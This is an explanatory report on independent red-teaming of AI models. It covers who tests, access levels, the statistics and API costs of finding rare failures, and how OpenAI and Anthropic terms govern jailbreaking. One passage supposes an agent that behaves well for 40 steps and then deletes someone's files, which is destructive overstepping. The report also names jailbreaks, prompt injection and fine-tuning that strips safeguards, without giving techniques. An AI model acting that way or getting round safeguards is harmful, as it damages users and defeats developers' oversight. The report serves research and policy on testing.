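# Who can afford and is allowed to red-team AI models independently

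## What independent red teaming is and what an outside tester needs

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The tester tries to make the model produce output its developer meant to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or someone's private data. Independent red teaming is done by people the developer does not employ, select or pay. They mostly test models after release, through the same paid services as everyone else, so the companies whose products they criticise set the prices they pay, write the rules they must follow and can close their accounts.

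The term "red team" comes from Cold War military simulations, in which the United States gave the enemy side the colour red and its own side blue, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre. Security professionals later borrowed the term for teams that attack a building or network, with the owner's authorisation, to test its defences. AI researchers use it more broadly. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, apply it to outside testing of released systems, with or without the company's explicit consent. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, is closer to the older sense. It describes a structured search for flaws, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". The glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues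 (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, doesn't mention developers and refers only to dedicated people or teams who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Both definitions cover an outsider working without the company's consent, but NIST's does so only because it says "often".

### Red teaming, capability evaluation and auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. This includes red teaming and also capability evaluation, which measures how well a model does something, such as what share of a set of programming problems it solves. Capability evaluations often use benchmarks, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) characterises by their fixed test sets.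 Because the questions stay the same, scores for different models are comparable. A red teamer working by hand has no fixed set of questions, so she reads each answer and adjusts her approach until the model fails. She ends up with a demonstrated failure and, if she kept good notes, a way to reproduce it.

The distinction between red teaming and benchmarking has blurred since researchers began to automate their attacks and report the share that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses this confusion and cites Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for the view that red teaming is a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative testing. That description seems right for manual red teaming but fits automated studies less well, since a fixed list of attacks run against several models is effectively a benchmark.

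An audit covers more than red teaming does. As Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They think auditing the most advanced AI requires deep access to non-public information. A red teamer can show that a model gives out private data, but it takes an auditor with access to records such as meeting minutes to find out whether the company knew and released the model anyway. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accordingly treats AI red teaming as one part of a larger programme of testing and validation, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out.

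### Who the outsiders are

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people report AI flaws, places testers on a scale of independence from in-house staff, through contractors, to people with no tie to the developer. Employees can test a model before release and look inside it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Commissioned evaluators are outside organisations that test by agreement with the developer or under a legal mandate. They include government institutes, specialised nonprofits and outsourcing firms like those whose staff were interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025). They often have more access than the public, but they depend on the developer for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, faced losing access to both companies' new models.

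Independent testers need no invitation, and their backgrounds vary. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 long interviews with people in a wide range of jobs who set out to make language models misbehave. Interest had grown rapidly after the chatbot releases of late 2022, but formal red teams were still rare. A few enthusiasts kept public collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and model developers drew on those collections.

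Many of the testers who publish work at universities. Longpre and colleagues' 2024 paper has 23 authors, most of them academics, along with staff of two nonprofits (EleutherAI and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance) and a film artist, Reid Southen. Journalists were testing automated systems before chatbots existed; the usual example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that scores criminal defendants. Security researchers come from an older field, where finding and reporting security flaws in other people's products is ordinary work. Testers' reasons also vary. Participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) mentioned competitions, gaps in the technical literature and the need to check models against the European Union's AI Act.

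In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models. It was the best-known mass red-teaming event, but it was not strictly independent because the companies had supplied the models for that purpose.

### How a tester reaches a model

The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed. The weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model responds, stay on computers the developer controls, and outsiders send requests and get answers. A person can do this in a chat window. Researchers who need to send thousands of requests use the API, an interface that lets a program send them. They pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of one. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware.

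Testers' access to a model also varies. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or the raw scores used to pick the next token. White-box access includes the full internals and lets the tester retrain the model. Outsiders who test closed models nearly always have black-box access, but if a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with a powerful enough computer can work with them directly.

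Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block, reroute or flag them, so an API customer may not be dealing with the model alone. The developer's terms of service also require testers to follow its usage policy, which sets out permitted and forbidden uses. If a tester breaks the policy, the developer can close the account or take legal action.

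### Why closed models give their owners more control

As Longpre and colleagues pointed out in 2024, using a closed chatbot requires an account, and its outputs are not publicly visible. By contrast, researchers can query a search engine without logging in and can read other people's posts on a public social network.

The account lets the company link a customer's requests, notice what the customer is testing and stop it. Outputs are private, which protects ordinary users but also prevents outsiders from seeing how the system responds to other people. There is no public record, for example, of what a chatbot has told worried parents about fevers. A researcher who wants to know must generate the evidence herself by sending requests through an account the company can close. Developers also publish little about where and how people use their systems.

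Social media companies restricted researchers with weaker tools than these. They used their terms of service to limit the collection of public posts, and researchers reported suspended accounts, cease-and-desist letters and a general fear of liability. Some of the work stopped or never began. In 2022 Abdo and colleagues responded by proposing protections for journalists and researchers who study platforms, which later became a model for proposals about AI. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that the restrictions, together with federal legislation, worsened the spread of harmful content. That would be hard to prove, because nobody can count the studies that never happened or say what they would have changed. The effect on the researchers is easier to establish because they described it themselves.

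### The case for outside testing

Outsiders have found serious flaws in released models. Longpre and colleagues' 2024 survey of such work includes safeguards that worked much less well in some languages than in others, models that leaked private data, and a weakness in developers' paid retraining services that let customers remove a model's safeguards without detection. Outsiders have also tested for bias by gender and race, as Behzad and colleagues did with LinkedIn's talent search in 2026. Longpre and colleagues report in *FLARE-AI* that the results complemented LinkedIn's own evaluations.

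These examples come from researchers who want more access, so they are not a neutral sample, and they cannot show that the companies would never have found the same flaws. But the products were already on the market, and their developers had either missed the flaws in their own tests or found them and not fixed them. Either way, people outside the company had reason to want to know.

Brundage and colleagues attribute the weakness of in-house testing to limited knowledge and to incentives. A company cannot foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose system, and a close-knit team tends to dismiss its own doubts. The company is also racing competitors to release, which pressures its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. No in-house team is large or varied enough to stand in for hundreds of millions of users. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes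 the aim of red teaming as a view of a system's whole "harm surface", which is a lot for one company's staff to cover. Outsiders cannot easily check the in-house results either, because, as Stanford HAI complains, companies do not release evaluations that others could reproduce.

Some of the clearest evidence that outside testing helps comes from commissioned evaluators rather than independent ones. Brundage and colleagues cite the British and American government institutes, which had the developers' cooperation and found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. That record doesn't show how much an uninvited tester with an ordinary account can add, and Brundage and colleagues warn that public access may miss risks that lie below the surface. The main argument for uninvited testers, despite their shallower access, is that the company doesn't select them. A company that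 chooses its examiners can choose lenient ones, or decline to invite a harsh one back.

### The case for restricting it

Testers and attackers send similar requests, which gives developers a serious reason to restrict testing. A request for working malware looks the same whether the sender plans to report the failure or use the code, and the company cannot see what happens to the answer afterwards. Successful tests can also cause harm, since people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers could get the exemption by making the same claim.

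The same similarity also leads companies to block legitimate work by mistake. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) relays reports by the news site 404 Media that some people who used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to reverse-engineer their own devices received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One had been studying Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer said the blocks were mostly accidental. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news report, describes security researchers leaving American models for open alternatives, some of them Chinese.

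Longpre, Kapoor and six of their co-authors on the 2024 paper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, add that strict enforcement can deter honest researchers more than attackers. A researcher who depends on an account for other work will avoid risking it, while an attacker has less reason to care. They propose a safe harbor for good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to improve safety and takes care to avoid harm. They concede that the hard part is telling researchers from attackers, but think independent third parties could do it. Much of the disagreement is about how many attackers the restrictions stop for each tester they deter, which outsiders have no good way to measure.

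### What a study needs

Suppose a university group wants to find out how often a popular closed model gives dangerous medical advice to people who press it. The group needs money because rare failures take many attempts to find. If the model fails once in a hundred attempts, a run of 1,000 independent attempts will miss the problem only about once in 23,000 runs. If it fails once in a million, the same run will find no failures 99.9% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, checked eight evaluation suites against a formal version of this limit and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Cleverer attacks can help, but Kaur's result applies to them too. The strength of a test's evidence depends on how much its results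 differ between a safe and an unsafe model, and a high rate of successful attacks does not guarantee a large difference.

The group also needs permission, since usage policies generally forbid many of the requests it would send. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that the rules differ from company to company, so a plan that one developer allows may break another's terms. The group needs a stable account just as much, because a ban halfway through leaves the data set incomplete and can end unrelated projects that rely on the same account.

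Researchers need continued access to a fixed version of the model, because a developer can update or retire it during the study, and the later answers then describe a different system from the earlier ones. They also need to know which part of the system they are testing. When a closed service refuses a request, the tester often cannot tell whether a classifier blocked it, the model declined or the interface cut off the reply. For the medical study these are different findings, and only a refusal by the model itself is a finding about the model.

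Testers need legal protection because American laws on computer intrusion and copy protection can make people liable for probing a system without permission, whatever their motives. Finally, they need the freedom to publish. Commissioned evaluators often have to negotiate for it, since developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Independent testers don't have to negotiate, but many are unsure what they can safely release, and some share their results only with close contacts. Formal reporting systems help only partly. Of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues surveyed for *FLARE-AI*, nine allow public disclosure but only three accept anonymous reports, which is a problem for testers who had to break the terms of service to find a flaw.

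## What a red-team study costs at API prices

A university group that wants to test a chatbot's medical advice can work out most of its budget before it sends a request. The API bill is the number of attempts times the cost of each attempt, which depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. The group also has to grade the answers and pay its staff, and it may have to repeat much of the work when the developer updates the model.

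### How many attempts

If the model gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous advice in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be at most 5%, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, n is about 3/p. A failure that happens once in 100 attempts takes about 300 attempts to find, and one that happens once in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

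A tester who sees no failures in n attempts can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that a model rarely fails therefore costs much more than showing that it sometimes does. If a jailbreak works one time in 20, a tester will probably see it succeed within 60 attempts, which cost a few dollars. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million attempts without a failure.

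The rule assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the group sends 30,000 rewordings of the same 30 questions, it learns a lot about those questions but much less about what worried parents ask. The rule also gives only the number of attempts needed to see a failure, and measuring how often failures happen takes far more. To estimate the rate to within about 20% either way, the group needs to see roughly 96 failures, which takes about 960,000 attempts if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

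### A single-turn test

In a single-turn test, each attempt is one request and one answer. Developers quote prices per million tokens and charge about five times as much for output (the text the model writes) as for input (the text it reads). Anthropic's *Pricing* equates a token with three-quarters of an English word as a rough guide. A 2,000-token request is therefore about 1,500 words, enough for a long set of instructions and a patient's story, and a 1,000-token answer is about 750 words.

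At the $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5.1, each attempt costs two cents to read and five cents to write, so the whole test of 30,000 attempts costs $2,100. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for its successor, which lowers the cost to 5.6 cents per attempt and $1,680 for the test. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google charges half as much for two of its Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. A promotion that had halved their prices ended on November 30, 2026, so a tester who budgeted at November's prices would have had to pay twice as much from December.

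| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $1,680 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 | $1,680 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $840 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $840 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $0.15 | $630 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $420 |

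The least reliable number in this budget is the estimate of 1,000 output tokens per question. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and Google Cloud bills that reasoning as output. If the model writes 5,000 tokens per question, most of them reasoning, the test on Fable 5.2 costs $6,480. Researchers can measure the actual output length with a pilot of a few hundred requests.

A group that can wait for its answers can lower its bill without weakening the evidence by submitting its requests as a batch, for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half price. That brings the Fable 5.2 test down to $840. But the group can't read one answer before writing the next prompt, so batches suit a fixed list of questions better than red teaming in which each prompt depends on the last answer.

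The other discount is caching, in which the developer stores text that many requests share and charges less to reuse it. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are the same instructions every time, caching saves about $350 on Fable 5.2. It can't save much more than that, because most of the cost is for output. Anthropic lets customers combine the two discounts, so the test could cost as little as $665.

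A smaller sample also saves money, but it gives the group less confidence in the result. The next table shows this trade-off for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on Fable 5.2.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | $560 | $280 |
| 15,000 | 78% | $840 | $420 |
| 30,000 | 95% | $1,680 | $840 |
| 46,000 | 99% | $2,576 | $1,288 |

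Halving the sample saves the same $840 as using a batch, but it raises the chance of missing the problem altogether from 5% to 22%. A group short of money should therefore take the batch discount before it cuts anything else.

### Grading, labor and repeat runs

Reading 30,000 answers at a minute each takes 500 hours, which costs $30,000 if a nurse or doctor does it for an assumed $60 an hour. The group will want a second model to do the first pass. If that model processes the question, the answer and 500 tokens of instructions, then outputs a 100-token verdict, grading the whole set costs about $120 with GPT-6.2 Sol at OpenAI's batch price. It costs about $6 with GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller model, on Flex, a discounted service that OpenAI is winding down.

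Cheap graders make mistakes, which matter more when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the group gets about 300 false alarms along with the three real failures it expects. Checking them at three minutes each takes 15 hours and costs $900. Missed failures are harder to notice, but the group can estimate the miss rate by giving the grader answers that people have already marked as dangerous. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the group needs 37,500 attempts instead of 30,000 to keep its 95% chance of finding one.

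A month's work by one of the group's own researchers, to write the prompts and code and interpret the results, adds about $9,600 at the same hourly rate. The API bill is therefore a small part of the total cost of a professional single-turn study. For an unpaid student or hobbyist, tokens may be the only cash expense.

Red-teaming each new version of a model multiplies the API bill. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as developers change their systems, and the same is true of red-team results. Repeating the 30,000 attempts on three versions of a model costs about $5,000 at Fable 5.2's prices. That would show whether each version fails at all, but not whether an update changed the failure rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1 in 10,000, the group needs roughly 235,000 attempts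 on each version, which costs about $13,000 per version.

### An agent test

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps. At each step it can use a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, and it reads the result before acting again. The model keeps no memory between requests, so each request normally includes the whole history of the task. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the fiftieth. Over N steps it reads 2,000 × N(N + 1)/2 tokens in total, or 2.55 million for 50 steps.

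Reading those 2.55 million tokens costs $25.50 at $10 per million and $20.40 at Fable 5.2's $8. If the model writes 1,000 of the tokens in each step and its tools return the rest, output adds $2, bringing one run on Fable 5.2 to $22.40. A modest study that runs each of 25 scenarios 20 times has 500 runs and costs $11,200, excluding the cost of grading the transcripts.

Caching affects this budget far more than the single-turn one, because the model has already processed nearly all the input. Of the 2.55 million input tokens, 2.45 million are rereads, which cost $0.49 at $0.20 per million. Storing the 100,000 new tokens costs $1, since Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep text for five minutes. With output, a run costs $3.49 and the study $1,745, which is 84% less than without caching. The saving depends on the agent keeping a steady pace. If a tool takes ten minutes to return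 a result, the stored text expires and the tester pays to store the whole history again.

Batch discounts are much less useful for agents, because each step has to wait for the one before. For that reason, Anthropic offers no batch discount on its hosted agent service. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. With the 40% discount, a 50-step run would take more than 16 days if every step waited the full eight hours, although a tester could keep many runs going at once.

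The evidence from the agent study is also much weaker. If an agent completes twenty runs of a scenario without failing, its failure rate there could still be as high as 14%. Cutting to five runs per scenario lowers the study's cost to about $440, but raises that limit to 45%. To look for a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, the group would need 30,000 runs, which would cost about $105,000 with caching and $672,000 without. Few independent testers could pay either sum, so they have to build scenarios in which failure is fairly likely, and they can't say much about how often agents fail in ordinary use.

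### What published evaluations cost

The best public cost figures come from capability evaluations of agents. They are a fair check on these estimates because an agent run costs the same whether the tester is looking for competence or misbehaviour. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That is about half the $3.49 above, which seems reasonable for an average over many models and tasks.

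*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used an expanded version of the same data and counted 242 evaluations, each of one agent on one benchmark. They cost about $46,000 in total, an average of $190 each. Running one agent on all the selected benchmarks cost a median of about $800, which a university department could easily afford.

Longer tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) drew on a public record of what recent models cost on five software benchmarks. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems and one of the cheaper benchmarks per task, cost several hundred dollars. One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, where the runs are longer, cost more than $1,000 for two of three models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. At that top price, running every task 20 times would cost a red teamer over $44,000.

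*EarlyEval* proposes to save money by predicting a run's outcome partway through and stopping it. In tests on three benchmarks, this greatly reduced steps and tokens while keeping success rates and rankings close to the originals. Stopping early would be riskier in red teaming, because an agent can behave well for 40 steps and delete someone's files at the forty-first, and a predictor trained on few such cases has little basis for predicting them. It is safer when the tester already knows where in the task the failure should appear.

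Pilot runs are also an imperfect guide to the final bill. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which reanalysed part of Kapoor and colleagues' data, found that costs estimated from a sample of tasks may not match the cost of running the agent on all of them. An agent may reread files or retest its work many times on one task and hardly at all on the next, and the software around the model also affects how much it does this. The paper also warns that the data may be too limited to confirm the differences in accuracy between cheaper and more expensive agents, so a tester who pays for the top-ranked agent may not get a more accurate one.

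For someone with no budget, Kapoor and colleagues' most useful contribution may be their published logs of all the agents' model calls, about 2.5 billion tokens. Anyone can search them for misbehaviour without paying for new runs. However, the agents are from 2025, and nobody was trying to make them fail.

### Rate limits and spending caps

Spending caps may prevent testers from running studies they can afford. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes three standard tiers of API customer, with monthly spending caps of $500 for Start, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. New customers may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic raises automatically as they build a history. Anthropic says these starting limits help protect against fraud and abuse.

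The monthly spending cap delays a study far more than the rate limits do. On the Start tier, Fable 5.2 can generate up to 100,000 tokens a minute, fast enough to finish the single-turn test of 30,000 attempts in five hours. But at that speed the group would spend its $500 in about an hour and a half, then have to wait until the first of the next month. At standard prices, the test would use four months' allowances. With the batch discount, it would use two on Start or one on Build. The cached agent study would take four months on Start, and the uncached one almost two years. A long wait also makes it more likely that the developer will update or retire the model before the study is finished.

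Customers can ask Anthropic for a higher tier or spending cap through its website, and Anthropic's *I'm encountering 429 errors* says they can request higher rate limits once they use at least half of their current ones. This is probably a small nuisance for an established laboratory. A newcomer has to persuade the company whose model she wants to criticise to raise her limits, or else build up a spending history first.

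OpenAI ties its tiers more directly to spending. An organisation moves up through Build, Launch and Grow as the total credit it has bought passes set thresholds, and OpenAI separately approves a monthly usage limit for each organisation. Both companies also restrict sudden increases in traffic, so a script that sends all its requests at once can get errors even when it is under its per-minute limit. Anthropic exempts batches from the restriction on sudden increases, and even a customer on its Start tier can put 100,000 requests in one batch.

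These errors can also spoil the data. When a customer reaches the monthly cap, Anthropic's API returns the same general type of error as it does for sending requests too fast, but retrying won't help. A script that doesn't check for errors might record thousands of them as refusals, making the model look safer than it is. Testers should log the error codes and remove failed requests before calculating any rates.

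### Flat-rate subscriptions

A subscription looks attractive to a tester who can't afford API prices. Anthropic's Max plan costs $100 a month, and a heavy user may get far more usage from it than $100 would buy through the API. But for much of 2026 it has been unclear whether subscribers may run automated programs on such a plan.

New wording in the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, barred people from using their subscription logins in any other tool (Engineer's Codex, *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*). After an outcry, Anthropic said that nothing was changing. But in April it cut off outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and sent their users to the API. The head of Claude Code attributed the cutoff to strain on the company's servers (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic announces 'programmatic credit pool'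 as agentic tool use rises*, 2026). In May the company announced a compromise. From June 15, automated use would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan.

That change never took effect. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, the company paused it on June 15, and automated use, including through outside apps, still counted against ordinary subscription limits. On October 7 Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans without changing that rule. Max subscribers get $100 a month, subscribers on the larger Ultra plan get $200 and Team customers get up to $500. Free, Pro and Enterprise customers get none.

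A Max subscriber can use her plan to run scripts and also gets credits worth the price of the subscription. The credits on a $100 plan pay for about 1,800 single-turn attempts on Fable 5.2, about 3,600 in batches, or 28 cached agent runs. That is enough for a pilot, and 1,800 attempts are enough to find failures that occur more than about once in 600.

Planning a large study around a subscription would be unwise. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* says that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", and thousands of hostile prompts a week are hard to describe that way. The company also reserves the right to enforce its rules on logins without notice. Subscribers who reach their limit can continue at standard API rates, so the subscription saves them nothing on further use. A study planned in March around an outside agent program would have lost its access in April, regardless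 of what the company decided in June.

### Falling prices and longer runs

The price of any given level of capability keeps falling, so one could argue that the problem is solving itself. Anthropic charged $15 and $75 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4, its leading model in mid-2025, and by October 2026 it charged $4 and $20 for the much more capable Opus 5.5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, which would lower the cost of a task even at a constant price per token. This claim is plausible, though it comes from the vendor.

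The argument is mostly right for single-turn tests. The medical study would have cost $3,150 on Opus 4 and costs $1,680 on Fable 5.2. Graders are now so cheap that they hardly affect the budget. Independent testers gain less from lower prices than ordinary customers do, because they usually need to test the newest model people are using and can't substitute a cheaper one that is just as capable. Even so, most university groups and some individuals can afford a $1,680 test.

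An agent rereads its earlier text at each step, so without caching, the cost of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Runs only 37% longer would cancel the 47% fall in input price from Opus 4 to Fable 5.2. Caching slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Past about 300 steps in this example, rereading old text costs more than everything else combined, even at Fable 5.2's very low cache price.

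| Fable 5.2, 2,000 new tokens per step | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 2.55 million | 250.5 million |
| One run without caching | $22.40 | $2,024 |
| One run with caching | $3.49 | $79.90 |
| 500 runs with caching | $1,745 | $39,950 |

A run of 500 steps would fill Fable's million-token context window. Anthropic charges the same rate per token up to that length, but Google Cloud doubles the input price of an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, once a request passes 200,000 tokens. Agent software can save money by summarising earlier steps to keep the history short. This changes the model's input, so the tester should summarise the same way as the product she is testing.

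Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model that each do part of the job. If a thousand subagents each made one cached 50-step run, a single trial would cost about $3,500, more than twice the cost of the whole single-turn study. Twenty trials of one scenario would cost $70,000, and even if the model failed none of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

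## What the terms of service allow and forbid

A group that can afford a study must still check whether the developer allows it. The rules are in at least two documents. The usage policy applies to every customer, and a contract covers matters such as automation and who owns the answers. People who use a model on a website or in an app accept a consumer contract, while API customers accept a commercial one, so the same test can be allowed through the API but forbidden in the app.

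Anthropic's new usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, and OpenAI's followed on November 20. Both companies forbid jailbreaking without their permission.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from intentionally bypassing a model's guardrails "without prior authorization". One example is "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" through jailbreaking or prompt injection. Prompt injection usually means planting instructions in text the model will read.

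OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "circumventing our safeguards" and, as a separate item, "unsolicited safety testing". The same list bans terrorism and weapons development. OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing" there, but its ordinary meaning is any safety test that OpenAI didn't ask for, which comes close to a definition of independent red teaming. A tester may therefore break this ban without ever using a jailbreak.

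The contracts add further limits. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to individuals who use the chat products. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement cover API customers. The OpenAI agreement also forbids bypassing "safety mitigations".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy in force from | November 20, 2026 | November 12, 2026 |
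| Jailbreaking | Forbidden, along with "unsolicited safety testing" | Forbidden without prior authorization |
| Who can give permission | OpenAI, case by case, to "specific partners" | Anthropic |
| Automated querying | Normal through the API; consumer terms forbid automated extraction of output | Allowed with an API key; otherwise only where Anthropic explicitly permits it |
| Multiple accounts | API contract forbids evading usage limits | Forbidden for avoiding detection, getting round guardrails or evading a ban |
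| Training on outputs | Forbidden for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Forbidden for any AI model without prior authorization |
| Publishing results | Customers own outputs; API customers need permission for public statements about their relationship with OpenAI | Customers own outputs |

The limits on automation matter most to someone who wants to test the product ordinary people use. Using a script to operate ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's consumer terms even if every prompt is harmless. The API allows scripts, but the app may add instructions or filters that the API lacks, so a tester who needs the app has to enter prompts by hand. At two minutes each, 300 conversations take ten hours, and if none of them fails, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

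Whether Anthropic allows multiple accounts depends on what they are for. A laboratory can keep separate accounts for separate projects, but it can't open a second one to hide a jailbreak study. Anthropic also forbids customers from giving access to anyone it has banned, so a suspended researcher can't keep working through a colleague's login.

Testers often train small models, for instance to grade answers or write attacks. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict training only for competing models, but its usage policy covers any "AI model". A classifier that sorts Claude's answers into harmful and harmless doesn't compete with Anthropic's products, but on a literal reading of the policy it still needs permission. OpenAI's current ban is narrower and probably doesn't cover such a classifier. An older version of OpenAI's *Business terms* expressly allowed customers to train classifiers on outputs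 if they didn't distribute the classifiers.

OpenAI's ban on training rival models covers outputs from evaluations if someone later uses or supplies them for that purpose. A group that publishes its transcripts so that others can check them isn't supplying them for training, but it can't control who downloads them, so a licence that forbids such training would be sensible. OpenAI also bans attempts to extract a model's "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards, which rules out one way for an outsider to get grey-box access.

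Neither API contract requires customers to get permission before publishing a model's outputs. Anthropic classes inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, so the customer decides whether to release them. OpenAI restricts public statements about the business relationship. This probably doesn't prevent researchers from naming the model they tested, but a group that wants to thank OpenAI for free credits should ask first.

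Consumer accounts are riskier for critics. Anthropic forbids individual users from doing anything that it reasonably believes exposes it to detriment "of any type, including reputational harms". The clause seems aimed at misuse, but a well-publicised study of a chatbot's failures also harms its maker's reputation. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such clause among their use restrictions, which is another reason to work through the API.

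### Why Anthropic's exception for security research may not help

Anthropic's policy makes an exception for security research and testing "on systems you own or operate", with the authorization of the system's owner, or within the scope of an authorized bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy. A red teamer might think this exception covers her because she runs her own script on an account she pays for.

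The exception begins with the words "This section", so it applies only to the section on breaking into computers and networks. The jailbreak clause is in another section, "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", which has no exception for research. So the group may use Claude to look for security holes in its own web server, but the exception doesn't let it jailbreak Claude.

Applying the exception to the whole policy would make little difference. Anthropic owns and operates the model, so the owner's authorization would have to come from Anthropic, and the jailbreak clause already requires that.

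The terms are harder to apply when an organisation has built its own product on the model. Suppose a hospital builds a patient chatbot on Claude and hires a security firm to attack it with prompt injection before patients use it. The hospital can authorise attacks on its own software, but some of the guardrails are inside Claude, and Anthropic's clause explicitly mentions prompt injection. Anthropic would probably not object, since testing a product before release is ordinary good practice, but the wording doesn't clearly permit it.

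That leaves bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, and disclosure policies, which set out how to report them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the vulnerabilities it covers. The version of its public bug bounty rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026 also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content.

Anthropic has run separate, invite-only bounties for jailbreaks. For the first, it asked experienced AI security researchers to apply. A later one, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), ended in May 2025. Another programme followed, to test the safety classifiers on Claude Opus 4. People accepted into such a programme have permission for the work it covers.

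Anthropic still invites jailbreak reports from everyone else. Its disclosure policy and bounty rules both give an address for them. It also has a public form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past safeguards on many different harmful requests. The form covers only jailbreaks that elicit information related to biological threats.

A tester could argue that a company that asks the public for jailbreaks has agreed to let people look for them. That argument would be weak, since the policy requires authorization before the attempt and an invitation to report comes afterwards. The exclusion in the disclosure policy also leaves her without clear rules once she has found something. Anthropic's promise not to take legal action doesn't plainly cover her, and neither does its request that researchers wait for written notice before publishing.

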